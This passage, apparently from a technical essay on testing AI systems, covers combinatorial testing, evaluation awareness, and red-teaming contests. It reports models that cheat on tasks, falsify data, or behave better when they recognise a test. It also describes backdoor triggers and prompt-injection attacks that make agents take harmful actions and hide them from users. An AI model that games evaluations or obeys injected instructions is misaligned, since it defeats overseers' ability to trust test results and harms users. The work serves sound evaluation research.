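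The method also needs near misses, because they give the tail a slope to extrapolate. Failures that accumulate should provide them, since a query that meets some of the conditions for harm is then likely to have a higher elicitation probability than a query that meets none. In a pure conjunction, a query that meets two of three necessary conditions may be no more likely to cause harm than one that meets none. For the model that answered Michael in German, a sample without the name would contain only zeros, and no line fitted to them could predict the jump. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test may be too small to capture the extreme tail, and any test that omits a hidden trigger has this problem, however large it is.

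### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that a system behaves in a test as it would in use. A language model may not, because it can often distinguish the two. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 records of conversations and agent tasks came from a test or from real use; 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. It measured how often a model rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, for which guessing would give 50%. The results ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model in each company's family did best.

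Part of this skill may come from recognizing writing style. In a separate experiment, models from three companies all judged real conversations written by Claude models to be more like real use than those written by other models. More importantly, Li and colleagues asked the models directly, and a model that can answer the question may not consider it while working on a task.

OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found unprompted mentions of being tested in 50.6% of samples of Astra's written reasoning at the highest reasoning effort. In one of Apollo's simulations, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that false data would cause. The rule of three would put the rate with that explanation below 0.015%. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's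 alignment in either direction, because the model often recognised the tests and there was little time for testing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

Models may recognise tests more often than their written reasoning shows. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of each of the six models it studied to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

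#### Does recognition change behaviour?

The evidence is mixed on how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers added or removed statements about being tested in a model's reasoning. This changed how often the model took covert actions in one experiment, but had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models in another. Experiments that altered models' internal activity also changed their behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied by model.

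peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that offered an obvious chance to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. At these rates, ten runs of Fable 5.2 would all be clean about half the time with the line, and less than 2% of the time without it.

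This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line may also have worked partly as a hint about how to behave. The model still cheated on a different task, which had a grading flaw that nobody had planted as a trap. This suggests it may have learned to avoid recognisable traps more than to avoid cheating.

Anthropic's own tests do not settle how much a clean record proves. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, released with Fable 5.2. Investigators who could read the model's internal activity judged that recognizing a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, the company gives little indication of whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

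A model may behave well in a test because it thinks it is being watched, or badly because it thinks the test is a simulation and nothing in it is real. Astra often considered that the UK institute's exercises might be simulated. If it attacked outside targets only when it had correctly concluded that they were simulated, those 60 attacks would be much weaker evidence about what it would do on the real internet.

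#### What recognition does to the rule of three

Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of tests. Let $p_{\text{rec}}$ be its failure rate when it recognises a test and $p_{\text{use}}$ its failure rate otherwise, including in real use. The failure rate in testing is then

$$r\,p_{\text{rec}}+(1-r)\,p_{\text{use}}.$$

If the model never fails when it recognises a test, only the other tests provide evidence, and a clean record gives

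$$p_{\text{use}}<\frac{3}{(1-r)\,n}.$$

If the model recognises half of 3,000 clean tests as tests, the upper limit on its failure rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. If it recognises 99% of them, only 30 tests count and the limit is about 10%. A developer who doesn't know how often the model recognises tests without saying so can't tell which limit applies. Even the adjusted limit may be too low, because it assumes that unrecognised tests are as likely to provoke a failure as recognised ones. An obvious trap may be both the test most likely to provoke a failure and the easiest to recognise.

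Tests that closely resemble real work reduce the problem. In OpenAI's replay of its staff's coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, far less often than in Apollo's tests. The rate in the original traffic, which came from several models, was only 0.76%. When OpenAI excluded every task where Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is good evidence that the improvement over Sol does not depend on test awareness that the models stated, but they may also have recognised tests without saying so.

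## Does testing combinations systematically find the failures?

The model that answered in German did so only when three conditions held together. Its training data included the poisoned lists, the data also included the clean lists, and the prompt mentioned Michael. Three yes/no factors have eight combinations. A tester who could afford only four tests might choose these:

| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | Name in prompt |
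|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |

With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the four tests are 000, 011, 101 and 110. Any two columns contain all four pairs of values, so the tests trigger any fault that depends on only two of the factors. But the German answers required yes for all three factors (111), so the model would pass all four tests.

A covering array of strength $t$ is a set of tests in which every combination of values of any $t$ factors appears at least once. These four tests form an array of strength two. The interaction strength of a failure is the smallest number of factors that must take particular values to trigger it. For the German answers, that number is three. An array is certain to include the trigger only if the array's strength is at least the failure's interaction strength.

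A weaker array may include the trigger by luck, and a tester can improve the odds. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, prove that swapping 0 and 1 throughout a column leaves every pair covered. Doing this to all three columns gives 111, 100, 010 and 001, which reveals the German answers without adding any tests. But no test now has exactly two conditions present, and if one of the factors were a filter that suppressed the fault, the tester would need such a test.

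### How the number of tests grows

Serra and colleagues give three rules for building an array of strength two from yes/no factors when the number of tests is even. Each factor gets a column listing its value in every test. Half the values in each column must be 1, no two columns may be the same, and no column may be the exact opposite of another. With four tests, there are six columns in which half the values are 1, and they form three pairs of opposites. Keeping the column that starts with 0 from each pair gives 0011, 0101 and 0110. When these columns are placed side by side, the rows are the four tests above.

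To see why the rules work, suppose that two factors were never both 1 in the same test. The second would be 0 in every test where the first was 1. Since each factor is 1 in exactly half the tests, the second would have to be 1 in all the other tests, which would make it the exact opposite of the first. Supposing that any other pair of values is missing leads to a similar contradiction.

With six tests there are 20 balanced columns, or ten after removing opposites, so six tests cover every pair of settings of ten switches. Testing all their combinations would take 1,024. In general, $N$ tests can cover all pairs for at most

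$$k=\binom{N-1}{\lceil N/2\rceil}$$

yes/no factors, so even 1,000 factors need only 14 tests. So few are enough because each test covers many pairs at once. One test of ten switches covers 45.

Higher strengths require many more tests. Any $t$ factors with $v$ values each have $v^t$ combinations, and a single test contains only one of them, so an array needs at least $v^t$ tests. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) say in the NIST guide *Practical Combinatorial Testing* that the number of tests grows in proportion to $v^t\log n$ for $n$ factors. In their example, a phone has nine settings and 172,800 combinations. Covering all pairs takes 29 tests, all triples 137, all sets of four 625 and all sets of six 9,168.

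No simple formula gives the smallest array in general, so programs search for small ones, for example by repeatedly adding the test that covers the most missing combinations. Some combinations may be impossible, such as a browser and an operating system it doesn't run on. A tester can't just delete the tests that contain them, because those tests may be the only ones that cover certain other pairs. Serra and colleagues note that finding the smallest array becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, which means no known method is fast in every case.

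### How many conditions did past software failures need?

The case for such arrays rests on studies of ordinary software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and counted how many conditions each failure needed. One condition was enough for 67% of the failures, two for 93% and three for 98%. They compared this with earlier studies, in which no failure in a web browser or web server needed more than six conditions. Of 109 medical device recalls, only three involved more than two conditions, and none more than four. NIST's *Our Research Program* says that later work found the same maximum of six in thousands of failure reports.

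The way people write programs may explain this. In an example from the NIST guide, a program checks whether pressure is below 10 and, if so, whether volume is above 300. The faulty code runs only when both are true, so the failure requires two conditions. A failure that required six conditions might need six nested checks.

However, testing pairs is not always enough. In a NASA spacecraft's planning software, testing all pairs of input values found over 80% of the faults in some parts but only about half in others. According to the guide, pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of faults or more.

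These studies could count only failures that somebody noticed and described. Of 342 recall reports, 109 had enough detail to count the conditions involved, and a failure that needs six rare conditions might occur too rarely for anyone to observe it. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo found that failures in released products needed fewer conditions than failures found during development. This is some reassurance, because we would expect the reverse if testing before release had left mostly complex faults behind, but they compared only a few systems. *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, NIST's summary of six studies, calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive".

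There is also evidence that covering more combinations helps find faults. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, compared 295,624 test suites for open-source programs. The share of value combinations that a suite covered predicted how well it detected faults.

### Does the pattern carry over to learned models?

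A neural network has no written checks of this kind. It combines many small contributions, so a failure may require many factors even without deeply nested logic. In the earlier example of eight alterations that each lowered a score slightly, any five caused an error. An array of strength two isn't guaranteed to include a test with at least five alterations, but a single test with all eight would reveal the problem. Testing for accumulated effects therefore requires applying many alterations at once, whereas testing for conjunctions requires trying varied combinations.

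There is little evidence on how many conditions must combine to make an AI system fail. In the NASA system, failures that needed two conditions outnumbered those that needed three by about five to one. For the agent updates that Zhang and colleagues combined, the ratio was 43 to 18, or about 2.4 to one. The ratio may differ for agents in general, but this result gives no reason to expect that testing pairs will be enough.

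Testers also have to decide what counts as a factor. The specification of an ordinary program usually lists its inputs and often shows where its behaviour should change. If a door opens only between 9 am and 5 pm, a tester can try times just before and after each limit and treat the other times within each range as equivalent. Testers of an image model have no similar specification of how much blur a photograph can have before the model misreads it, and they can't assume that two similar amounts of blur will have the same effect. And if nobody lists the name Michael as a factor, an array of any strength may leave it out.

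Test inputs are of little use if nobody knows the correct outputs, which the NIST guide calls the test oracle problem. Perturbations avoid this problem because they leave the correct answer unchanged. Randomness also makes failures easy to miss. If a combination causes a failure in only 10% of tries, a tester needs 29 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it, so an array of 13 tests becomes 377 runs.

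### 441 versions of every question

To find out what a reduced set of tests misses, someone has to run the full set at least once. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) did this for models that answer questions about photographs. It altered each photograph in one of five ways (blur, noise, compression, brightness or contrast) and each question in one of five ways (typos, neighbouring keys, look-alike characters, spacing and punctuation, or case), with four strengths for each kind of change. Every question therefore had 441 versions: one original, 20 with only the image altered, 20 with only the text altered and 400 with both altered.

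Four open models answered all 441 versions of each of 1,500 questions, producing about 2.6 million answers. The joint versions reused the same altered images and texts as the single ones, so if a model passed both single versions but failed the joint one, a new, harder typo could not be the cause. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL still answered "Black" when the photograph was slightly blurred or when look-alike characters replaced some letters in the question, but it answered "Brown" with both changes.

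The table starts with the questions that each model answered correctly in the original version and in all 40 single-change versions. The last two columns cover only the questions that also passed a limited set of joint tests, and show how many of them failed a joint test outside that set.

| Model | Questions that passed | Failed at least one of 400 joint tests | Still failed after passing the 25 strongest | Still failed after passing 100 at equal strengths |
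|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 61.4% | 42.3% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 550 | 21.3% | 8.8% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 28.7% | 14.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 25.8% | 11.4% | 7.0% |

The last two columns are residual failure, the share of cases a test suite accepts that still fail under conditions it left out. If $n$ questions pass the initial tests, $a$ of them fail somewhere among the 400 joint tests, and a smaller suite finds $d$ of those, then

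$$\text{discovery}=\frac{d}{a},\qquad \text{residual failure}=\frac{a-d}{n-d}.$$

For Qwen2.5-VL, 155 of the 540 questions failed at least one joint test. The 25 strongest tests found 92 of these, a discovery rate of 59%. The other 448 questions passed all 25, but 63 of them failed another joint test, a residual failure rate of 14.1%.

A question can pass the strongest test and fail a weaker one. For Qwen2.5-VL, tests with the strongest image change and the second-strongest text change would have caught more than half of the questions that the 25 strongest tests missed. One reason is that Wan and Wang generated each strength separately, so a stronger text change could introduce errors into different words than a weaker one did. Stronger changes can also offset each other, as Duan and colleagues found in their tests of images and text.

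#### More tests, more chances to fail

A question has ten times as many chances to fail in 400 joint tests as in 40 single ones, which could exaggerate the danger of combinations. In the Qwen2.5-VL group, only 0.51% of the joint answers were wrong. If those failures had been spread randomly across the questions, about 87% of the questions would have failed at least once. Only 28.7% did, because the failures were concentrated, with about seven per affected question.

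A smaller sample of joint tests gives a fairer comparison. Wan and Wang calculate that 25 random joint tests, fewer than the number of single tests, would find about 43% of the affected questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 44% for Qwen3-VL. That is 11% to 12% of all the questions that had passed the single tests. These results don't show that joint changes do more damage than single ones overall, since single changes had already eliminated 42% to 50% of the questions that the two Qwen models first answered correctly.

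Random variation does not explain the results. When Wan and Wang reran every joint failure of the Qwen models, about 90% recurred. Grading errors matter a little more. They reviewed 71 failures from questions that had failed only one joint test, where a single wrong grade would change the result, and judged 57 valid. If the same share holds for all such questions, the figure for Qwen2.5-VL falls from 28.7% to about 27%.

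The percentages also depend on the list of changes. With three kinds each of image and text change instead of five, the affected share falls to about 16% for Qwen2.5-VL and 15% for Qwen3-VL. A longer list would probably raise it, so residual failure in this study is a lower limit on what a wider search would find. The four models are small, with 2.7 to 8 billion weights, and larger ones may fail less often. Duan and colleagues found joint failures in larger commercial models, but no one has run the full set of 441 versions on those models.

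A newer model can also fail where its predecessor passed. Qwen2.5-VL answered 385 questions correctly in all 441 versions of each question. On 78 of those questions, the newer and more accurate Qwen3-VL got at least one version wrong. For 36 of the 78, it answered the original and every version with only one change correctly, so only the tests that combined changes revealed the failure.

### Which combinations should testers try first?

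Few developers can run 400 joint tests on every question, so it matters which ones they run first. Wan and Wang compared four ways to choose 25 of them. They skipped duplicates, such as cases where an edit had left a short question unchanged, so the strongest tests do slightly better here than the 59% above. The table shows the share of affected questions that each method found.

| Model | Random | Pairwise arrays (average) | Strongest first | Other models' past failures |
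|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 46% | 51% | 61% | 66% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40% | 55% | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 43% | 53% | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL | 44% | 57% | 68% | 80% |

Covering arrays found more failures than random choice but fewer than the rule of starting with the strongest changes. Wan and Wang built 64 arrays, and for every model even the best array found fewer affected questions than that rule did. This is because of how they defined the factors, which were the kind of image change, its strength, the kind of text change and its strength. With these factors, an array of strength two, meaning one that covers every pair of factor values, takes 25 tests. It tries each kind of image change with each kind of text change once, at only one of the 16 possible pairs of strengths. The 25 strongest tests also try each pair of kinds once, but always at full strength. The arrays have to include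 every pair of strengths, so many of their tests use weak changes, which seldom cause errors.

If the tester instead treats the whole image change as one factor and the whole text change as another, each with 20 values, covering every pair takes all 400 tests. "Every pair covered" can therefore mean 25 or 400 tests of the same system, so readers need the list of factors to know what the phrase guarantees.

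Wan and Wang's most successful test order ranked the 400 joint conditions by how often each had made the three other models fail in earlier tests, from most to least. They always used different photographs for learning the order and for testing it. With ten tests, this order found about 70% of the affected Qwen questions, while starting with the strongest changes found about 30%. By 200 tests, the difference had almost disappeared.

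An order learned from the same model's earlier results was barely better for LLaVA or the Qwen models. This suggests these models share weak points, as the work on transfer would predict. The gain for BLIP-2 was too small to distinguish from chance.

Collecting the records from three other models took 327,000 to 420,000 queries, compared with 10,000 to 13,000 to screen and test a new model on 300 questions. The method therefore suits a developer who tests one version after another and keeps the results, because the records then already exist. It also prioritises failures that earlier models had, so weaknesses peculiar to the new model may come late in the order or not appear at all.

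### Covering neurons instead of inputs

Testers who can look inside a model could try to cover combinations of its internal states, so they wouldn't have to choose input factors. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed this method, called DeepCT. It treats a neuron as active if its output is above zero, and measures how many on/off patterns of neurons in the same layer a set of inputs produces.

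Suppose a layer has four neurons and four inputs produce the patterns 0000, 0101, 1010 and 1111. There are six pairs of neurons with four possible patterns each, or 24 in total. Neurons 1 and 3 always match, and so do neurons 2 and 4, so four of the 24 never occur. The inputs cover the other 20, or 83%.

Ma and colleagues tested two small networks that read handwritten digits. They chose 50 images that had each been randomly changed 10,000 times without causing an error. A program then searched for small changes that would produce neuron patterns not yet covered, and about 10% of the inputs it generated caused errors. The search found errors that random changes had missed, but coverage may not be the reason. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that faults credited to high coverage more likely came from searching for adversarial examples.

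Coverage of single neurons has an even weaker record of finding failures. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes an experiment in which 25 random images activated almost every neuron of a digit classifier but missed several errors. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that increasing neuron coverage reduced the number of defects detected and made test inputs less natural. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the faults that test sets found and concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of fault detection.

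More elaborate measures can have more basic problems. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined a leading measure based on how widely neuron outputs vary. If a neuron outputs 10 and −10 for two inputs, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs for which it outputs 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so the larger test set appears to cover less. The measure's inventors had suggested ignoring inputs that lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues found differences of up to 10.4% from order alone.

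Covering combinations that have a clearer meaning may still be useful. Kim and colleagues' method learns the main features in which inputs vary, then covers combinations of those features. Its coverage correlated strongly with the faults found. For language models, *RACC* (2026) measures how far a test set activates safety-related concepts in the model's representation, both singly and in combination. It reports better results than neuron coverage at identifying effective jailbreak prompts. That makes it useful for choosing among prompts, but high coverage would not show that every effective prompt had been found.

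### Predicting joint results without running the tests

In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) use tests with one or two changes to predict the results of tests with three or four. With three kinds of change at five strengths each, there are 15 single tests, 75 tests of pairs and 125 tests of triples. Arif and colleagues run the single tests and the pairs, then train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the tested model's accuracy on the rest.

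If the changes acted independently, we could predict a model's accuracy under all of them by multiplying its accuracies under each one. A model that is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three separate changes would be right $0.9\times0.8\times0.7=50.4\%$ of the time under all three. The random forest can also learn from pairs whose joint effect is larger or smaller than this rule predicts.

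On five tasks, including reading traffic signs and recognising questions with the same meaning, the method predicted overall accuracy with an error of less than 7% and saved 60% to 80% of the model runs. In the region where all three changes were at medium to high strength, from which the random forest had seen no results, the largest error was about 11 percentage points.

This method is useful for estimating how quickly a model gets worse as conditions deteriorate, but it predicts averages rather than which inputs will fail. For the Qwen models, fewer than 0.6% of joint answers failed among the questions that had passed every single test. A prediction error of several percentage points would hide failures that rare, even though they affected more than a quarter of those questions. The method also depends on signs of failure in the smaller tests, as forecasts based on near misses do, so it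 cannot predict a failure that appears only when all three changes are present.

### Prompts, skills and training data

Testers have started to use designed combinations on language models too. *TCARD* (2026) studies prompts that each contain exactly three of 15 optional components, a limit set partly because models follow instructions less well as the number of instructions grows. This gives 455 possible prompts. The paper aims to estimate how much each component helps, so it chooses a set of prompts in which the components appear about equally often.

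Limiting each prompt to three components greatly increases the number of tests needed to cover every pair. Without the limit, seven tests would cover every combination of settings for each pair of 15 yes/no components. With it, each prompt includes only three of the 105 pairs of components, so including every pair takes at least 35 prompts.

The same problem affects tests of agent skills. Thirteen installations could cover every pair of the 651 skills that passed Wang and colleagues' individual check, but each would contain roughly 300 skills. No user installs that many, and one disruptive skill could prevent the others from running properly. With ten skills per installation, covering all 211,575 pairs would take at least 4,702 installations. Checking the lists of capabilities first and testing only the pairs that look risky would take less work.

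*From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment* (2026) splits logic problems into separate statements and asks models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to judge formulas that join them within a single question. This can expose errors in reasoning about several statements at once, but unlike a covering array, it doesn't guarantee that every combination of the listed conditions appears.

For training data, each row of an array may require training a separate model. Six training runs would cover every pair of ten optional data sources, which is practical for small models but expensive for large ones. Testers would then have to give each model suitable prompts, such as ones that mention Michael.

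Arrays are most useful for settings that have a few distinct values and no obvious strongest one, such as the language of a request, the type of file, the tools an agent may use and the permissions it has. Starting with the strongest value worked well for blur and typos, but languages such as French and Japanese can't be ranked by strength. Arrays are also easier to use when a program can detect failures, for instance by checking whether a private file left the computer.

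The order of events needs separate treatment. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warned that ordinary arrays may work less well for software that depends on sequences, and the NIST guide has a chapter on arrays that cover different orders. Two tests can cover every pair of events in both orders, one running a list of all the events and the other running it in reverse. With an agent, however, the tester controls only outside events, such as when a message arrives or a file changes. The agent chooses its own steps, so a planned sequence of tool calls may never occur in the test.

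## What does red-teaming find that other tests miss, and what does it leave?

Red-teaming can test an agent whose steps the tester cannot plan. The tester, who may be a person or a program, usually tries a case, judges how close it came to a failure, and uses that judgement to choose the next one. This lets a red-teamer follow up anything odd that turns up, whereas a covering array combines only the factors that somebody has listed.

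Suppose an agent leaks a file only if six settings each take one particular value out of ten. One combination in a million causes the leak, so random testing needs a million tests on average, and about three million for a 95% chance of finding it. Now suppose that the tester can score each run by how many steps the agent took towards a leak, and that each correct setting adds one step. The tester starts with any combination, changes one setting at a time and keeps every change that raises the score. Each setting needs at most nine further tries, so the search finds the leak within $1+6\times9=55$ tests.

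This advantage comes entirely from the score. If the failure is a pure conjunction, each run shows only "leak" or "no leak", so every test before the leak scores zero and the tester can't tell what to try next. After 55 different tests, the tester has had a 55-in-a-million chance of finding the leak, no better than with random testing.

A misleading score can make guided search worse than random testing. Suppose the tester scores how suspicious the agent's replies sound, and each correct setting makes them sound more innocent until all six are in place. A search that keeps only the changes that raise the score will discard each correct setting and never find the leak.

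### Finding a fall that happens once in 110,000 runs

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues studied simulated agents at DeepMind that had learned either to drive a car or to keep a human-like body standing. A failure meant hitting a wall or falling over. The typical standing agent fell once in 110,000 runs, and the researchers recorded only whether it fell, so almost every run got the same score.

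The researchers got a more useful signal from weaker versions of the same agent, which fail more often. Using records from training, they trained a network to predict how likely each starting situation was to cause a failure. Their search drew many random situations, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. They compared this search with random testing and with replaying situations that had caused failures during training. The table gives the expected number of runs to find one failure, for the median of five agents.

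| Method | Driving | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Random situations | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Replayed training failures | No failure found by replay | 10,000 |
| Guided by predicted risk | 5 | 33 |

The guided search took about six minutes to find a fall by the standing agent, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, while random testing took 77 hours. Even 300,000 random tests, about as many runs as it took to train the agent, would have had more than a 5% chance of finding no fall. Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the standing agent, and 36 never failed in random tests, so those tests could not rank the 36.

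The method depends on the finished agent failing in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. If somebody adds a hidden trigger in the last stage of training, records of earlier versions will not reveal it. The experiments used small simulated agents without language, so we cannot infer from the speed-up how much a guided search would help with a language model.

### Large exercises on current models

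The largest public exercises have relied on people to find attacks. Gray Swan runs the Arena, a website where people compete for prizes by attacking AI models in simulated settings. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest there in which the agents had simulated tools and rules to follow. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later contest in which the attacker controlled only a piece of outside material that the agent read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it from the user.

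| | 2025 contest | Contest reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 (3.4%) | 8,648 (3.2%) |
| Models that withstood every attack | 0 | 0 |

The two success rates are not comparable because the tasks and definitions of success differed. The differences between models are more informative. In the later contest, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants got Gemini to carry out all 37 target behaviours, but got Opus to carry out only 13 in about 12,000 attempts.

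For every model, the number of successes kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. This suggests that participants were not running out of successful attacks, but it is weak evidence that they kept finding new weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could reword one successful attack and have each version counted. One participant wrote an entire group of 63 nearly identical attacks.

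Experts hired to look for failures have also kept finding them, though more slowly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system the UK institute tested. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that for some models the time needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Since every system eventually failed, the time to the first failure is a more informative measure than the share of systems that failed.

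Newer models have done better still on some tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026) describes another contest in October with $300,000 in prizes. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that models had become substantially more robust since 2024, and that fewer people now had both the skill and the willingness to attack them.

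### People, programs and mixed teams

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) summarises the usual case for automation, which is that human red-teaming needs skilled people, planning and a lot of time, while programs are cheaper, faster and more consistent. The review favours combining human and automated red-teaming. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), automated attempts succeeded more often on most challenges, but people sometimes did better on those that needed creativity.

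Results from ordinary computer security are similar. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that teams using AI solved challenges faster, but the top human team solved more of them. Adding human-made attacks to machine-made ones also seems to help a program, though by only four to eight percentage points in one study. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a system that chooses attacks from a library. It succeeded 75% of the time with only human-made attacks, 78% with only its own, and 82% with both according to the paper's table, or 86% according to its text.

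An automated searcher may also miss failures because it is less capable than its target. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A developer who tests a new model with an older one may therefore find no failures mainly because the older model is a poor attacker. The same problem may eventually affect human red-teamers.

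An attacker's success rate is a poor measure of how varied its attacks are. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) had several models repeatedly attack one deliberately vulnerable computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85% of runs. GPT-4o-mini did so in only 56%, but took 98 different routes in 100 runs. A tester would choose the Gemini model to confirm a known weakness, but might choose GPT-4o-mini to find as many weaknesses as possible.

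*ASPIRE* (2026) measures whether a search has found varied failures or kept repeating one kind. If a share $p_k$ of the failures belongs to kind $k$, one of its measures is

$$1-\sum_k p_k^2,$$

which is the chance that two failures drawn at random, with replacement, are of different kinds. A search that finds 25 failures of each of four kinds scores 0.75. One that finds 97 of one kind and one each of the other three scores 0.06, although both found 100 failures. The result depends on how the tester divides failures into kinds. ASPIRE does this separately by the harm caused, the method of attack and the place where the attack entered.

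Counting new failures is harder. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores novelty by distance from its starting examples and known attacks, and has experts check a sample for false alarms. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the field has no standard definition of success, and argues that automation should support human judgement instead of replacing it.

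Costs are even harder to compare. The 2025 contest offered $171,800 in prizes, less than $3 per successful attack, but that figure leaves out the cost of running the contest and the time of people who won nothing. Many of the successful attacks were probably also variations on one another.

### Why fixed attack sets flatter a defence

A fixed set of attacks allows a fair comparison between two systems, but it becomes easier to defend against over time. Developers can train against published attacks, and the people who wrote those attacks could not target weaknesses in later defences. A real attacker can study a new defence and change the attack.

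*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, compares known attacks with attacks developed for a particular model. CAISI tested an agent based on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor had. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used one group of tasks to develop new attacks for this model and tried them on held-out tasks, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, so their success was not limited to the original tasks.

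A tester who used only the known attacks would have concluded that the upgrade had nearly solved the problem. The model is now old, but testing only with known attacks can still make a system look safer than it is. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have easily defeated defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

Attacks collected from weak models can be especially misleading, because they can make a stronger model look safer than it is. In Dziemian and colleagues' transfer tests, none of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3-VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, though other attacks in the contest did. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the Arena, warns that tests without adaptive attacks give a false sense of security. Evaluators can keep an old set of attacks for comparing versions, but they also need to search for new attacks against each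 version.

### What a search result proves

One confirmed failure shows that a system can fail under the test conditions, but not how often it will fail in use, because the tester was deliberately looking for failures. Even the 3.2% success rate in the contest depends on which models and tasks the participants chose, how skilled they were and how often they repeated their attacks. They could also see the whole conversation before writing an attack, which a real attacker usually cannot.

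A failure may not recur reliably. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, but many did not. Repeating an attack measures how often that attack works, but not how often users or attackers will produce something similar.

Guided search can give an overall rate if the tester knows how strongly it favoured each case. If the search picks a situation 100 times as often as it occurs in use, each failure there should count as one hundredth of a failure. Uesato and colleagues used this correction, which statisticians call importance sampling:

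$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{P_{\text{use}}(x_t)}{P_{\text{search}}(x_t)}\,c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if the agent fails in situation $x_t$ and 0 otherwise. With 95% reliability, this estimated the standing agent's failure rate to within a factor of three after 15,000 runs, while random testing needed 510,000. The search must have some chance of choosing every situation that could cause a failure. The tester also has to know both probabilities, and nobody can say how likely a human red-teamer was to think of a particular attack.

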